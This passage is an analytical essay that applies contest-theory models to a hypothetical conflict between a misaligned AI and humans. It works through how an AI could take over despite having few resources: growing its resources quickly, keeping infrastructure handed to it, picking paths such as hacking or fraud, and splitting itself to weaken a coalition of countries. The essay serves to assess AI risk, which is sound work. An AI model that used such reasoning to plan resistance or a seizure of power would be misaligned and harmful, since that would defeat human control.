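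They also proved that suitable preferences for the decision-maker can produce almost any smooth two-sided function in which more input helps and the chance of winning can approach 0 or 1. A derivation is therefore weak evidence for a formula unless one can check whether its assumptions describe the conflict.

### What the axioms assume

Another approach is to choose general properties, or axioms, and derive the formulas that satisfy them. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives the general form this way. The contentious axioms concern smaller contests within a larger one, and *Generalized Contest Success Functions* (Rai and Sarin, 2007) states them separately. If the winner is known to be either A or B, their relative chances must be the same as in the full contest (*consistency*), and those chances must not depend on anyone else's input (*independence*).

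One can derive the general form by choosing any contestant as a reference and defining every other contestant's weight as its odds of beating that reference. Under consistency and independence, the odds between any two contestants then equal the ratio of their weights.

Independence is implausible when, for example, a third country's army ties down half of one side's troops. Jia and colleagues note that some empirical research has found that it fails in many real contests. In *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016) point out a problem with consistency. A football team with no chance of winning a tournament may still be able to beat another weak team, but consistency implies that it can never do so if the other team has even a tiny chance of winning the tournament.

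One more axiom determines whether the function takes the ratio or the difference form. *Scale invariance* requires the odds to stay the same when everyone's input is multiplied by the same number. Doubling an input, for example, must then multiply its weight by the same factor whatever the starting point. Only power functions such as x^m meet this requirement for every multiple, and they give the ratio form. *Translation invariance* requires the odds to stay the same when everyone adds the same amount. Each added unit must then multiply the weight by the same factor, which gives the exponential weights of the difference form.

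Scale invariance fails when luck averages out in larger contests. In the example where the higher total wins, a side with 10% more draws has about a 65% chance of winning with 11 draws against 10, 88% with 110 against 100 and 99.99% with 1,100 against 1,000. Translation invariance also fails, since a lead of ten draws gives a lower chance of winning at 210 against 200 (about 80%) than at 110 against 100. Hwang's integrated form with ρ = 0.5 reproduces this pattern when the sides are fairly close. *New contest success functions* (2014) derives another family of intermediate functions from a mixture of the two invariance axioms.

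Translation invariance is especially strange for groups. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages observe that if every member works one more hour, a group of 1,000 gains 1,000 hours and a group of 10 gains 10. The usual version of the axiom requires the odds to stay the same, which biases it against large groups. They propose a version in which the odds stay the same when each group's total rises by the same amount.

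With only two sides, the axioms are much less restrictive, because scale invariance requires the odds to depend only on R but doesn't require them to equal R^m. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages derive an alternative from a different axiom about pairs of contestants. In their function, the stronger side's chance of winning is one half plus a constant times the logarithm of R, up to a maximum of 100%. If a threefold advantage gives a 75% chance, a ninefold advantage guarantees victory. If the ratio form also gives 75% at threefold, a side with a ninefold advantage still loses one contest in ten.

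## Where does intelligence enter the function?

A contest success function has no term for intelligence, so anyone who uses one to model a conflict between AI and humans has to decide which part of the formula intelligence changes. Intelligence could raise the more intelligent side's effectiveness multiplier, reduce the luck in that side's performance, or make the whole contest more decisive. The choice matters most when the more intelligent side has far fewer resources. A higher multiplier always helps such a side, but less luck or a more decisive contest can make that side more likely to lose.

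### Getting more from each unit of resources

Suppose an AI gets ten times as much out of each unit of resources as humans do, but controls only a hundredth as many units. Its effective input is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 times that of humans, so R = 0.1. (In this section, R means the AI's effective input divided by humans', so it can be below 1.) In the ratio form, the AI wins 9% of the time if m is 1 and 1% if m is 2. With equal resources, the same AI would win 91% of the time if m is 1 and 99% if m is 2.

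The AI needs a multiplier of 100 to have an even chance with a hundredth of the resources, whatever the value of m. To win 99% of the time, it needs a multiplier of 9,900 if m is 1 and about 1,000 if m is 2.

These figures assume that m magnifies an advantage in intelligence as much as an advantage in resources. Rai and Sarin discuss a version that they credit to the economists Clark and Riis, in which each side's weight is a × x^m, so the exponent applies to resources x but not to the intelligence multiplier a. A tenfold multiplier then improves the odds tenfold for any m, while a hundredfold shortage of resources divides them by 100^m. If m is 2, the AI's chance of winning is 0.1% instead of 1%.

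Humans can use AI too, so the AI's advantage depends on the ratio of the two sides' multipliers. In the newsletter *AI #169* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes what he calls the Bismarck problem, in which a side with a genius as its adviser beats a side without one but loses to a side with a genius in charge. If AI advice raises humans' multiplier from 1 to 5, and an AI acting for itself has a multiplier of 10, the AI is only twice as effective per unit of resources. With a hundredth of the humans' resources, it would win about 2% of the time if m is 1.

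### Performing more consistently

Intelligence might also make a side's performance depend less on luck. In the probit form, suppose one side leads by 1 unit and each side's luck has a standard deviation of 1. The leader wins 76% of the time. If the leader removes all of its own luck, so that it always performs at its usual level, it wins 84% of the time. But if only the trailing side does this, its chance of winning falls from 24% to 16%.

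The trailing side loses when both sides perform as usual. Bad luck hurts it little because it would probably have lost anyway, but good luck can win it the contest. It therefore benefits from more variance, and tripling the standard deviation of its own luck raises its chance of winning from 24% to 38%. The leader then gains little from being consistent, since removing all of the leader's luck only lowers the trailing side's chance to 37%.

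Removing luck in this sense means giving up good luck as well as bad. An AI that avoided only its blunders would also raise its average performance, which helps whether it is ahead or behind. An intelligent side that was behind would presumably try to avoid blunders but still gamble.

*Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (Fang and Noe, 2018) gives examples of people taking risks under competitive pressure, such as fund managers who make riskier investments to get into league tables and presidents who start a war because they fear losing re-election. In its model, the only luck comes from the gambles contestants choose. Each contestant can pick any probability distribution over non-negative performance levels, as long as its average equals the contestant's ability.

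Suppose two such contestants know that their abilities are 100 and 60. If the stronger one always performs at 100, the weaker one can perform just above 100 almost 60% of the time and at zero otherwise, and so win almost 60% of the time. The stronger one therefore has to be unpredictable too. In equilibrium, it spreads its performance evenly between 0 and 200, and the weaker one wins 30% of the time. In general, the weaker contestant's chance of winning is half the ratio of its ability to its opponent's, which is 5% against a tenfold advantage and 0.5% against a hundredfold one. These last two figures are about half what the ratio form with m = 1 gives, even though the only randomness in this contest is what the contestants choose to introduce.

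So an AI that eliminated every accident on its own side might still face a real risk of losing to opponents who gamble. However, the model assumes a weak contestant can reach any level of performance if it does so rarely enough. An amateur runner, for example, can't arrange to break the world record in one race out of a hundred. If humans had no gamble that could beat a much more capable AI, being willing to gamble wouldn't help them.

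There may also be limits to how much luck intelligence can remove. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, partly because of chaos, in which tiny errors grow rapidly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends useful forecasts by only ten days. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that an agent able to influence a chaotic system even slightly could largely control its future, given precise enough measurements and models. That is a good reply when nobody else is influencing the system, but in a conflict the opponent is also trying to steer it and may be deliberately unpredictable.

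### Making the contest more decisive

If both sides use AI to gather information, plan and correct mistakes, accidents may decide fewer contests. In the probit example, halving the spread of both sides' luck raises the leader's chance from 76% to 92%. A higher m has the same effect in the ratio form.

| R | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 6% |
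| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

*The AI's chance of winning*

A higher m helps whichever side has more effective input, which need not be the more intelligent one. If the AI has half of humans' effective input, raising m from 1 to 4 cuts its chance of winning from 33% to 6%. At parity, m makes no difference. An AI with few resources would therefore do better in a confused conflict, where m is low, and would benefit from a higher m only once its effective input exceeded that of humans.

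However, a higher m also makes further gains in effectiveness more valuable. When the effectiveness multiplier is raised to the power m, doubling it doubles the AI's odds if m is 1 and multiplies them by 16 if m is 4.

Intelligence could also change how well one side uses large amounts of resources. Rai and Sarin allow the exponent on an input to differ between contestants, because they may differ in how they turn resources into effective input. Suppose an AI's exponent is 1.2 and humans' is 1. If each side has 100 units, the AI wins 72% of the time. If each has 10,000, it wins 86% of the time. An AI that could coordinate a million workers as smoothly as a hundred might have this kind of advantage, and small trials would underestimate the advantage.

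### Can intelligence replace resources?

If intelligence only multiplies a side's other inputs, it is useless to a side that has none. Whether intelligence works this way is a separate assumption, which can be examined using Rai and Sarin's framework. In that framework, each side combines several inputs into one effective input, and some of the inputs can be fixed, such as an athlete's talent.

A side's effective input can combine resources (x) and intelligence (y) in at least two ways. In the linear form, effective input is θx + y, so either input can replace the other, and one unit of resources is worth θ units of intelligence. In the Cobb–Douglas form, effective input is x^θ × y^η, so a side that has none of one input has no effective input.

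Suppose humans have 100 units of resources and 100 of intelligence, and an AI has 1,000 units of intelligence. In the table, θ and η both equal 1.

| AI's resources | AI wins if inputs multiply | AI wins if inputs add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83% |
| 1 | 9% | 83% |
| 10 | 50% | 83% |
| 100 | 91% | 85% |

Neither column is believable at the top. If the inputs add, an AI with no money, no machines and no way to communicate wins 83% of the time. If they multiply, an AI with no resources can never win, even if it could persuade people to lend it some.

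*Parametric Contest Success Functions* (Rai and Sarin, 2007) derives a family of functions that includes cases between the two. In one of them, effective input is y × (x + cy), where c is a small constant, so intelligence multiplies resources but also contributes something without them. If c is 1/1,000, the AI in the table wins 9% of the time with no resources. If its intelligence rises tenfold to 10,000 units, it wins 91% of the time, still with no resources. For a side with no resources, a tenfold gain in intelligence multiplies effective input by 100, because intelligence both substitutes for resources and multiplies that substitute.

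Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010), in *Multi-activity contests*, gave a formal argument for multiplying. They proved that, given some basic axioms, inputs must combine in the Cobb–Douglas form if scale invariance holds for each activity separately, and not just for all inputs together. They point out that the odds then don't depend on whether effort is measured in hours or minutes, but the linear form can also handle a change of units if θ is adjusted. The stronger assumption is that actually doubling both sides' intelligence would leave the odds unchanged. In the linear form, if the AI has one unit of resources, this doubling raises its chance of winning from 83% to 87%, because humans' larger resources then count for less.

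Which form is better seems to depend on the activity. Hausken (2016) gives competition for research budgets as a case for multiplying, because a proposal needs all of scientific value, a workable plan and impact. Building weapons is probably similar, since a brilliant design is useless without materials. In persuasion and hacking, intelligence can replace a lot of money and labour, though the attacker still needs a computer and a connection.

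Even when intelligence can't replace other inputs, a large enough increase may still be decisive. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion", because many other changes may have mattered as much as raw power. Suppose effective input is the product of intelligence and four other inputs, each with an exponent of 0.2. A thousandfold increase in intelligence then raises effective input only about fourfold. But if the sides started equal and m is 2, a fourfold advantage gives a 94% chance of winning.

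*AI #161 Part 2*, an earlier issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, mocks the argument that bottlenecks will keep superintelligent AI from being very different from current AI. The example supports part of each position, because bottlenecks can shrink an advantage from a thousandfold to fourfold without making it unimportant.

### Acquiring resources before the contest

Intelligence may do most of its work before the contest begins, by changing the inputs that each side brings to it.

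*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on LessWrong, describes much of human power as "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move money because banks accept their signature and passwords, not because of any ability that would be useful elsewhere. The essay describes intelligence as the ability to gain access that nobody meant to grant, as a hacker does. But it suggests that power usually grows in proportion to the power someone already has, and warns against thinking that intelligence determines how fast it grows.

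If that is right, a hundredfold gap in resources never closes when both sides grow at the same rate, but it can close quickly if the smaller side grows faster. Suppose an AI with a multiplier of 10 and a hundredth of humans' resources doubles its resources every month, while humans' stay the same. R rises from 0.1 to 1 in 3.3 months and to 10 in 6.6 months. If m is 1, the AI's chance of winning rises from 9% to 50% to 91% in about half a year, although it hasn't become any more intelligent. A forecast based on its current resources would badly underestimate its chance of winning, unless humans noticed the growth and acted first.

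The essay also allows for sudden jumps, for example if a superintelligence invented a technology that let it seize the planet's surface. According to the essay, a sufficiently superior AI could probably do something like this, but probably no individual human has ever gained power so drastically and quickly. Such jumps may become harder as people put more of the world behind secure locks.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued that even a misaligned AI without safeguards would fail to take over the world, because too many of the steps require capital and dealing with complex systems that are hard to predict. In the terms used here, capital is an obstacle because intelligence multiplies resources and the AI starts with few of them. The complex systems add luck that intelligence can't remove.

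*What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to Ball, describes a future in which AI already runs the military, critical infrastructure, laboratories and most jobs. Such an AI wouldn't have to raise capital, because people would already have handed it over. If it controlled as many resources as humans did and used them ten times as well, it would win 91% of the time with m = 1.

That is a strong answer to the objection about capital, but it depends on what happens to the resources in a conflict. An AI that manages a power station keeps it only if the staff can't take back control. If humans could recover 90% of what they had handed over as soon as they noticed a problem, the AI's resources would drop from 50 units to 5, against 95 for humans, and its chance of winning would fall from 91% to 34%.

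### Choosing or inventing the contest

An intelligent side can also look for a contest that suits it. An AI that would lose a war, for example, might win through commerce, fraud or cyberattack. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic analyses of AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily by many different paths. If an AI can choose among several paths, its chance of success depends on its best path rather than its average one.

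In Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, adding one activity can reverse the odds. Suppose humans have ten times as many factories as an AI, while the AI is a hundred times as good at hacking. If only factories count, with an exponent of 1, the AI wins 9% of the time. If hacking also counts, with the same exponent, the AI's odds are 100/10, or 10 to 1, and it wins 91% of the time.

Adding an activity also makes the contest more decisive, because the exponents add. If each exponent is 1, a side twice as good as its opponent at everything has odds of 2 to 1 with one activity and 4 to 1 with two.

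An AI might invent an activity in which humans have no ability, such as using a weapon they don't understand. Humans would then be certain to lose in this model, however many factories they had. That is plausible if the weapon could disable the factories, but much less plausible if the factories could keep producing arms, in which case the model should probably add the activities instead of multiplying them.

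Humans could try to block an activity that favours the AI, for example by disconnecting important machines from the internet. Arbatskaya and Mialon found that two contestants who are about equally good at an activity would both gain from banning it, because they would waste less on the contest. But each would be tempted to break the ban if the activity took few resources. By contrast, Hausken's *Additive Multi-Effort Contests* (2016) found that extra kinds of effort leave contestants better off when the efforts are added together and one of them has an exponent of 1. An AI whose best hope was hacking would have no reason to agree to a ban on it, so humans would have to impose one.

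### Are intelligence and power the same thing?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that people often confuse an AI that is superhuman at science and technology with one that is good at gaining power. Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that, by this definition, the most intelligent person alive was Donald Trump, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. If intelligence instead means something like skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together.

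The broad definition makes intelligence the same as effective input in a contest success function. "The more intelligent side usually wins" is then true by definition, and doesn't help predict what an AI that is brilliant at mathematics but controls nothing could do. Under the narrow definition, intelligence is part of the multiplier, and authority determines how many people and machines it multiplies. A scientist who works alone and is a hundred times as effective as an ordinary person has a ten-thousandth of the effective input of a leader who directs a million ordinary people.

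Patel is right that training an AI to write better code doesn't by itself give it the authority of a president. But the weak link between intelligence and power among humans is poor evidence that a much larger difference in intelligence would matter little. Suppose one standard deviation multiplies a person's effectiveness by 1.26 and their resources by 10, and that the two are unrelated. The correlation between effectiveness and effective input (the product of effectiveness and resources) is then only 0.1 on logarithmic scales, because people differ much less in effectiveness than in resources. Someone a thousand times as effective would still get a thousand times as much effective input from the same resources.

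In *AI #169*, published days after Patel's essay, Mowshowitz makes this point without the arithmetic, arguing that other factors outweigh extreme intelligence only within the human range and for someone acting through a single human body. The arithmetic doesn't show that an AI could become a thousand times as effective, since bottlenecks might prevent that, but evidence about presidents and physicists can't rule out that possibility.

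Patel's own evidence about groups also suggests a larger role for intelligence. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he notes that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with outcomes among nations, because people in smarter societies cooperate and save more. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor, while having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

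An AI may be more like a nation than an individual like Trevithick. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of Patel's essay imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable model pursuing the same goals. Such an AI could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social skill, which usually belong to different people. A reader of the original post similarly argued that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share memories. These replies weaken Patel's comparison with individuals, but an AI would still need resources because, as the forum commenter acknowledged, the number of copies depends on the available computing power.

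Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. This makes a sudden victory by an AI with few resources seem less likely, but it is less reassuring about a later conflict. If automated firms came to own most factories and computers, and their AI systems turned against humans together, the AI systems would have more resources as well as a higher multiplier.

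## Does a much weaker side give up or fight harder?

A capability advantage also affects how much each side chooses to commit. A weaker side might decide that resistance is pointless and save its resources, or that only an all-out effort gives it a chance.

The standard analysis assumes that each side loses the resources it commits, whether or not it wins, and keeps the rest. Each side maximises its expected winnings minus the value of the resources it commits. The *stake*, V, is the value of winning, which we assume for now is the same for both sides. Because each side now chooses its input, R in this section is the ratio of the two sides' effectiveness multipliers, which equals the capability ratio when both commit the same amount.

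In the ratio form, one more unit of input raises a side's chance of winning by about m·p1·p2/x, where x is what that side already commits. A side stops adding when the next unit is worth only what it costs, which happens when

x = m·V·p1·p2

The right-hand side is the same for both contestants, so they commit equal amounts and the stronger one's odds are R^m. But both commit less as the contest becomes more one-sided, because p1·p2 is largest when the chances are even.

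| R | Weaker side's chance (m = 1) | Each side commits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25V |
| 2 | 33% | 0.22V |
| 10 | 9% | 0.083V |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01V |

Economists call this fall in effort the *discouragement effect*. At a tenfold disadvantage, the weaker side commits a third of the effort it would at parity. This doesn't reduce its chance of winning below what R implies, because the stronger side cuts back by the same amount.

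The two sides cut back for different reasons. A favourite responds to more effort from its opponent by trying harder, while an underdog responds by trying less. The economist Avinash Dixit showed this in 1987, and *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) builds on his result. Suppose V is 100, m is 1 and a side's own multiplier is 1. Its best response to an effective input of 9 is 21. That rises to 25 against an input of 25, then falls to 21 against 49, 9 against 81, and zero against 100 or more.

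A stronger side can exploit this if it moves first and its opponent can see how much it has committed. With R = 10, it can commit 10 units, an effective input of 100, and the weaker side gives up. That is slightly more than the 8.3 units it would commit if both sides moved at once, but it raises its chance of winning from 91% to 100%. When m is 1, any side with at least a twofold advantage does better this way than if both sides move at once.

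An underdog that moves first has an incentive to commit less. It commits 2.5 units instead of 8.3, and the stronger side responds by cutting its commitment from 8.3 to 4.8. The underdog's chance of winning falls from 9% to 5%, but it is better off on average because the units it saves are worth more than the lost chance of winning.

### Fighting only some of the time

The formula for x holds only if the weaker side expects at least to break even by taking part. Its expected profit is V·p2·(1 − m·p1), which is negative when m·p1 is above 1. The equilibrium therefore exists only if m is no greater than 1 + R^(−m). This condition holds for every R if m is 1 or less. It holds up to an R of about 3.8 if m is 1.2, up to about 1.6 if m is 1.5, and only at parity if m is 2.

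Beyond that limit, the weaker side attacks unpredictably. It can't profit by always fighting, and if it always stayed out, the stronger side would commit less, making an attack worthwhile. If m is 2, R is 10 and V is 100, the stronger side commits 5 units. The weaker side commits nothing 90% of the time and 50 units the other 10%, which gives it an even chance of winning when it fights. Overall, it wins 5% of the time, compared with 1% if both sides always committed equal amounts.

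| m | Weaker side wins if both commit the same amount | Weaker side wins if both choose how much to commit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5% |

*R = 10*

Once m reaches 2, making the contest more decisive no longer reduces the weaker side's chance of winning, which stays at 1/(2R). The weaker side has the same chance in the all-pay auction, where it stays out 90% of the time if R is 10. When both sides compete, they vary their effort unpredictably. The stronger side uses its advantage to save resources instead of making victory more certain.

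If the stronger side has a thousandfold advantage and economises, with m = 2, the weaker side's chance of winning is one in 2,000 rather than one in a million. But this lower limit no longer applies if the stronger side cares much more about winning than about what it spends.

### Having more to lose

When the stakes differ, each side commits m·p1·p2 times its own stake. The side with three times as much at stake commits three times as much, and the stronger side's odds become

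odds = (R × V1/V2)^m

where V1 is the stronger side's stake and V2 the weaker side's, as long as the equilibrium still exists. A stake ten times as large makes up for a multiplier ten times as small. Ewerhart shows that the same substitution works in difference-form contests, where one can also trade either of them for a lower cost per unit of input.

Suppose an AI is ten times as effective as humans per unit of input, but humans have five times as much to lose. If m is 1, humans' chance of winning is 33%, up from 9% with equal stakes. They commit about 13 times as much as they would with equal stakes, so the weaker side fights harder in this case.

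Whether a much weaker side gives up or fights harder depends on how much each side believes is at stake. If humans thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that a conflict threatened their survival, and that they otherwise had nothing to lose, they would commit resources as if the stake were a tenth as large. This would lower their odds of winning as much as a tenfold loss of effectiveness.

### The paradox of power

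In the contests described so far, a losing side keeps whatever it didn't commit. Hirshleifer also studied conflicts in which the winner takes everything the two sides have produced. Each side divides its resources between fighting and production, often called guns and butter. A side's expected income is its chance of winning times the total resources both sides put into production.

Suppose one side has 200 units of resources and the other has 100, with equal multipliers and m = 1. In equilibrium, each puts 75 units into fighting, which is three quarters of the poorer side's resources but only three eighths of the richer side's. Each wins half the time and ends up with 75 units on average, so both are worse off than before and the richer side has lost its whole advantage.

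Hirshleifer called this the *paradox of power*. The poorer side has little production to sacrifice and much to capture, while the reverse is true of the richer side. UCLA's tribute page *Jack Hirshleifer* quotes his conclusion that conflict "can become an income-equalizing process."

When the initial gap is larger, the poorer side puts everything into fighting. The table below starts with 1,000 units against 100.

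| m | Richer side puts into fighting | Poorer side's chance | Ratio of average incomes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 30% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 235 | 15% | 5.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 198 | 6% | 15 to 1 |

The conflict narrows the tenfold gap if m is 1 or 2 but widens it if m is 4, even though the richer side then uses only a fifth of its resources to fight.

The weaker side also fights harder if its disadvantage is in effectiveness rather than resources. If both sides have 100 units but one fights ten times as effectively, then with m = 1 the weaker side puts 76 units into fighting and the stronger side 24. This gives the weaker side a 24% chance of winning, compared with 9% if both sides committed equal amounts. Any resources it saved would probably go to the winner, so it has little reason to save them.

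*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested this model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people, and the results supported the paradox. *The Paradox of Power*, by the same researchers, stresses that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough. The experiments are good evidence that people can respond to these incentives when the rules are clear, but weaker evidence about real conflicts, where a rich side may not know how much danger it is in.

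### When the weaker side submits

The difference form allows complete submission even when both sides move at once. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04, the sides are equally effective, and their stakes are 400 and 100. The side with the larger stake commits about 66 units and the other commits nothing. Their chances of winning, or shares of the prize, are 93% and 7%.

An extra unit changes the gap by one, so it changes the chance of winning by the same amount whichever side adds it. If that change is just worth its cost to the side with a stake of 400, it is worth only a quarter of its cost to the side with a stake of 100, so the second side stops adding units. One unit adds at most k/4 to a side's chance of winning, which is one percentage point here, so a side with a stake of 100 or less never gains by fighting.

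In the ratio form with m = 1, the same stakes would lead the two sides to commit 64 and 16 units, and the weaker side would win 20% of the time. The weaker side does better by submitting in Hirshleifer's example, because a 7% chance of winning without committing anything is worth about 6.7 units, compared with only 4 for a 20% chance that requires committing 16.

Ewerhart found four possible outcomes in the difference form. If neither stake is above 4/k, both sides commit nothing, which Ewerhart calls peace. If only one stake is above 4/k, or one is far larger than the other, the weaker side submits. In an insurgency, the stronger side always commits the same amount, while the weaker side usually submits but sometimes attacks with a larger force. In a war, both sides vary their effort unpredictably.

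With k = 0.04 and stakes of 3,000 and 200, for example, the stronger side commits about 125 units. The weaker side submits 98.5% of the time. When it does fight, it commits about 169 units and wins 85% of those contests. In this case, a long period of submission wouldn't prove that the weaker side had given up for good.

When the weaker side gets cheaper or better weapons, it can move from submission to insurgency and then to war. Ewerhart suggests that the fur trade in colonial North America may be an example, since it made firearms affordable for Native Americans from the early 17th century.

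Submitting makes sense in these models because the side that submits can still enjoy the resources it saves and keeps some share or chance of the prize. Neither reason would apply to a side that expected to be wiped out after surrendering.

### Golfers who play against Tiger Woods

The best-known evidence for discouragement comes from golf. In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), the economist Jennifer Brown compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the sport at the time. Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse* reports that opponents took 0.8 more strokes over four rounds when Woods was playing well, and that the effect was strongest among top-ranked players. According to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), Brown estimated that without this effect Woods would have earned $48.4 million from 1999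 to 2006 instead of $54.5 million.

Brown found no good evidence that risk-taking or intimidation explained why Woods's opponents played worse. According to Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump. This fits the idea that golfers try less hard when they have less chance of winning.

However, Woods's presence may not have made other golfers play worse. He tended to enter tournaments with higher scores, perhaps because the courses were harder. *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) found that top-ranked golfers took six more strokes on average in tournaments with Woods, but only about 1.1 more after adjusting for the course, the weather and other factors. The researchers couldn't rule out a difference of zero once they allowed for unmeasured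 conditions shared by everyone in a tournament.

The first-round results were somewhat stronger. Babington and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.87 strokes on top-ranked golfers when they copied Brown's choice of tournaments as closely as they could, but 0.68 after adding tournaments Brown had left out. The second estimate was borderline statistically significant. In 2014, Connolly and Rendleman had already raised the problems of the missing tournaments and the shared conditions. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo found that golfers whom the tour's partly random draw paired with Woods did no worse than others.

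Babington and colleagues then looked for the same effect with three other dominant athletes. When Annika Sörenstam played in a women's golf tournament, top-ranked opponents took 0.6 fewer strokes over the whole event, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither Hermann Maier nor Lindsey Vonn had a clear effect on the top-ranked skiers they raced against. Lower-ranked men were about 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to finish a downhill race when Maier took part, which is hard to explain as discouragement.

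This evidence doesn't support a large effect, but golf is a poor test of the two-sided model. The winner of a men's professional tournament receives 18% of the prize money, second place receives 10.8%, and about half the entrants receive something, so a golfer who can't beat Woods still has good reason to try. Scores also measure effort imperfectly, since a professional who tries much less hard might lose only a stroke or two.

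Other studies that Babington and colleagues cite do find discouragement. Less skilled programmers performed worse in contests that included star programmers, and in tournaments that favoured one participant, the others put in less effort.

### When discouragement fails or reverses

Kirkegaard shows that discouragement doesn't depend on the exact form of luck, at least when two contestants turn effort into performance in the same way. In a large family of such contests, weakening the underdog makes both sides try less hard, and strengthening the favourite widens the gap between their efforts. These results can fail when one contestant's performance is inherently more variable, as when one product developer has more unusual ideas than the other.

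Total effort can rise even when the underdog tries less hard. In the ratio form with m = 1, raising one side's stake from 100 to 400 lowers its opponent's input from 25 to 16 but raises its own from 25 to 64.

A stronger reversal is possible if the leader's efforts help the other side. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, point out that under the ratio form, extra effort by the leading side always makes the trailing side's effort less effective, which they call *suppression*. They propose a function that also allows *empowerment*, in which the leader's effort makes the trailing side's effort more effective. In a patent race, for example, a leader's discoveries may leak to a rival through imitation or staff who change jobs. Under empowerment, uncertainty about the opponent's costs makes contestants try harder, whereas under suppression it makes them try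 less hard.

Humans might benefit from empowerment if they could copy an AI's inventions or learn from its attacks. But Sorokin and Matros study contestants who have equal costs or draw their costs from the same distribution, so their results don't show how much empowerment would help a side that starts far behind.

Having lower costs doesn't always help either. In *Success in contests*, Levine and Mattozzi (2021) construct a contest in which one side has lower costs than its opponent at every level of effort but is certain to lose. Its first unit of effort is free, but each further unit costs more than it is worth, so it stops at one. The opponent has no free unit, but its cost per unit is low enough to make two units worthwhile, which guarantees victory in this contest. A large standing force may therefore be less useful than the ability to expand a small one at low cost. Levine and Mattozzi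 also prove that this can't happen if one side's costs are the same fraction of its opponent's at every level of effort. The side with lower costs then always gets a larger fraction of its stake, after costs.

### When survival is at stake

In a war for survival, a side that loses may have no use for anything it saved. If this is true of both sides, and their resources have no other use, each maximises its chance of winning by committing everything. Even if one side is much weaker, neither has a reason to hold back or anything more to commit, so the odds depend on the two sides' total effective resources.

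The table compares this case with the earlier ones. Both sides have the same resources, but one is ten times as effective.

| What happens to resources a side holds back | Weaker side wins, m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps its own, win or lose | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| The winner takes them | 24% | 15% | 6% |
| They are worthless to both sides | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |

An all-out conflict is the worst of the three for the weaker side whenever m is above 1. The weaker side's desperation gives it no advantage because the stronger side is equally committed.

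The weaker side does much better if it alone is desperate. Suppose humans commit all their resources, which are worth as much as the AI's whole stake. The AI is ten times as effective per unit of resources, but it weighs what it spends against what it could win. Humans then win 32% of the time if m is 1 and 14% if m is 2. If their resources were worth ten times the AI's stake and m were 1, the AI wouldn't fight at all. Human resources are unlikely to be worth that much relative to the stake if the prize is control of the world, because the prize would then include most of what humans had committed.

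So a lot depends on whether a more capable AI would economise on the resources it puts into the conflict. An AI that wanted those resources for some other purpose might accept a small risk of defeat to save them. An AI that expected humans to delete it if it lost, or that cared only about the probability of winning, would not have that reason to economise.

Humans also can't commit everything, since they have to keep producing food and power to stay alive. If this takes 60 of their 100 units, while an AI with the same resources needs only 10 for upkeep, the AI commits 90 units against 40. Its capability ratio is then 2.25 times its multiplier. Humans are not a single decision-maker either, so even if everyone's survival is at stake, each country or person may hope that others will do the fighting.

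## Can a coalition of weaker players offset one strong contestant?

Suppose an AI faces N countries. Each country has an effective input of 1 and the AI has an effective input of R, so R here compares the AI with a single country. The countries can pool their inputs and fight as one side, or each can compete separately. Using the ratio form for many contestants, which Jia and colleagues set out, the chance that the AI loses is

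pooled: N^m / (R^m + N^m)

separate: N / (R^m + N)

If there are 100 countries and the AI is 100 times as strong as each of them, pooling their strength always makes the sides equal. Competing separately can give the countries much better or much worse odds than pooling.

| m | Countries pool | Countries compete separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% |

*Chance that the AI loses, R = N = 100*

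Pooling helps only when m is above 1, because it replaces N separate weights of 1 with a single weight of N^m. If m is 2, the countries' combined weight rises from 100 to 10,000. If m is 0.5, it falls from 100 to 10, because luck matters so much that a hundred small attempts give a better chance than one large one. An AI could exploit this by splitting itself into 100 separate contestants with an input of 1 each, which would reduce the countries' chance from 91% back to 50%.

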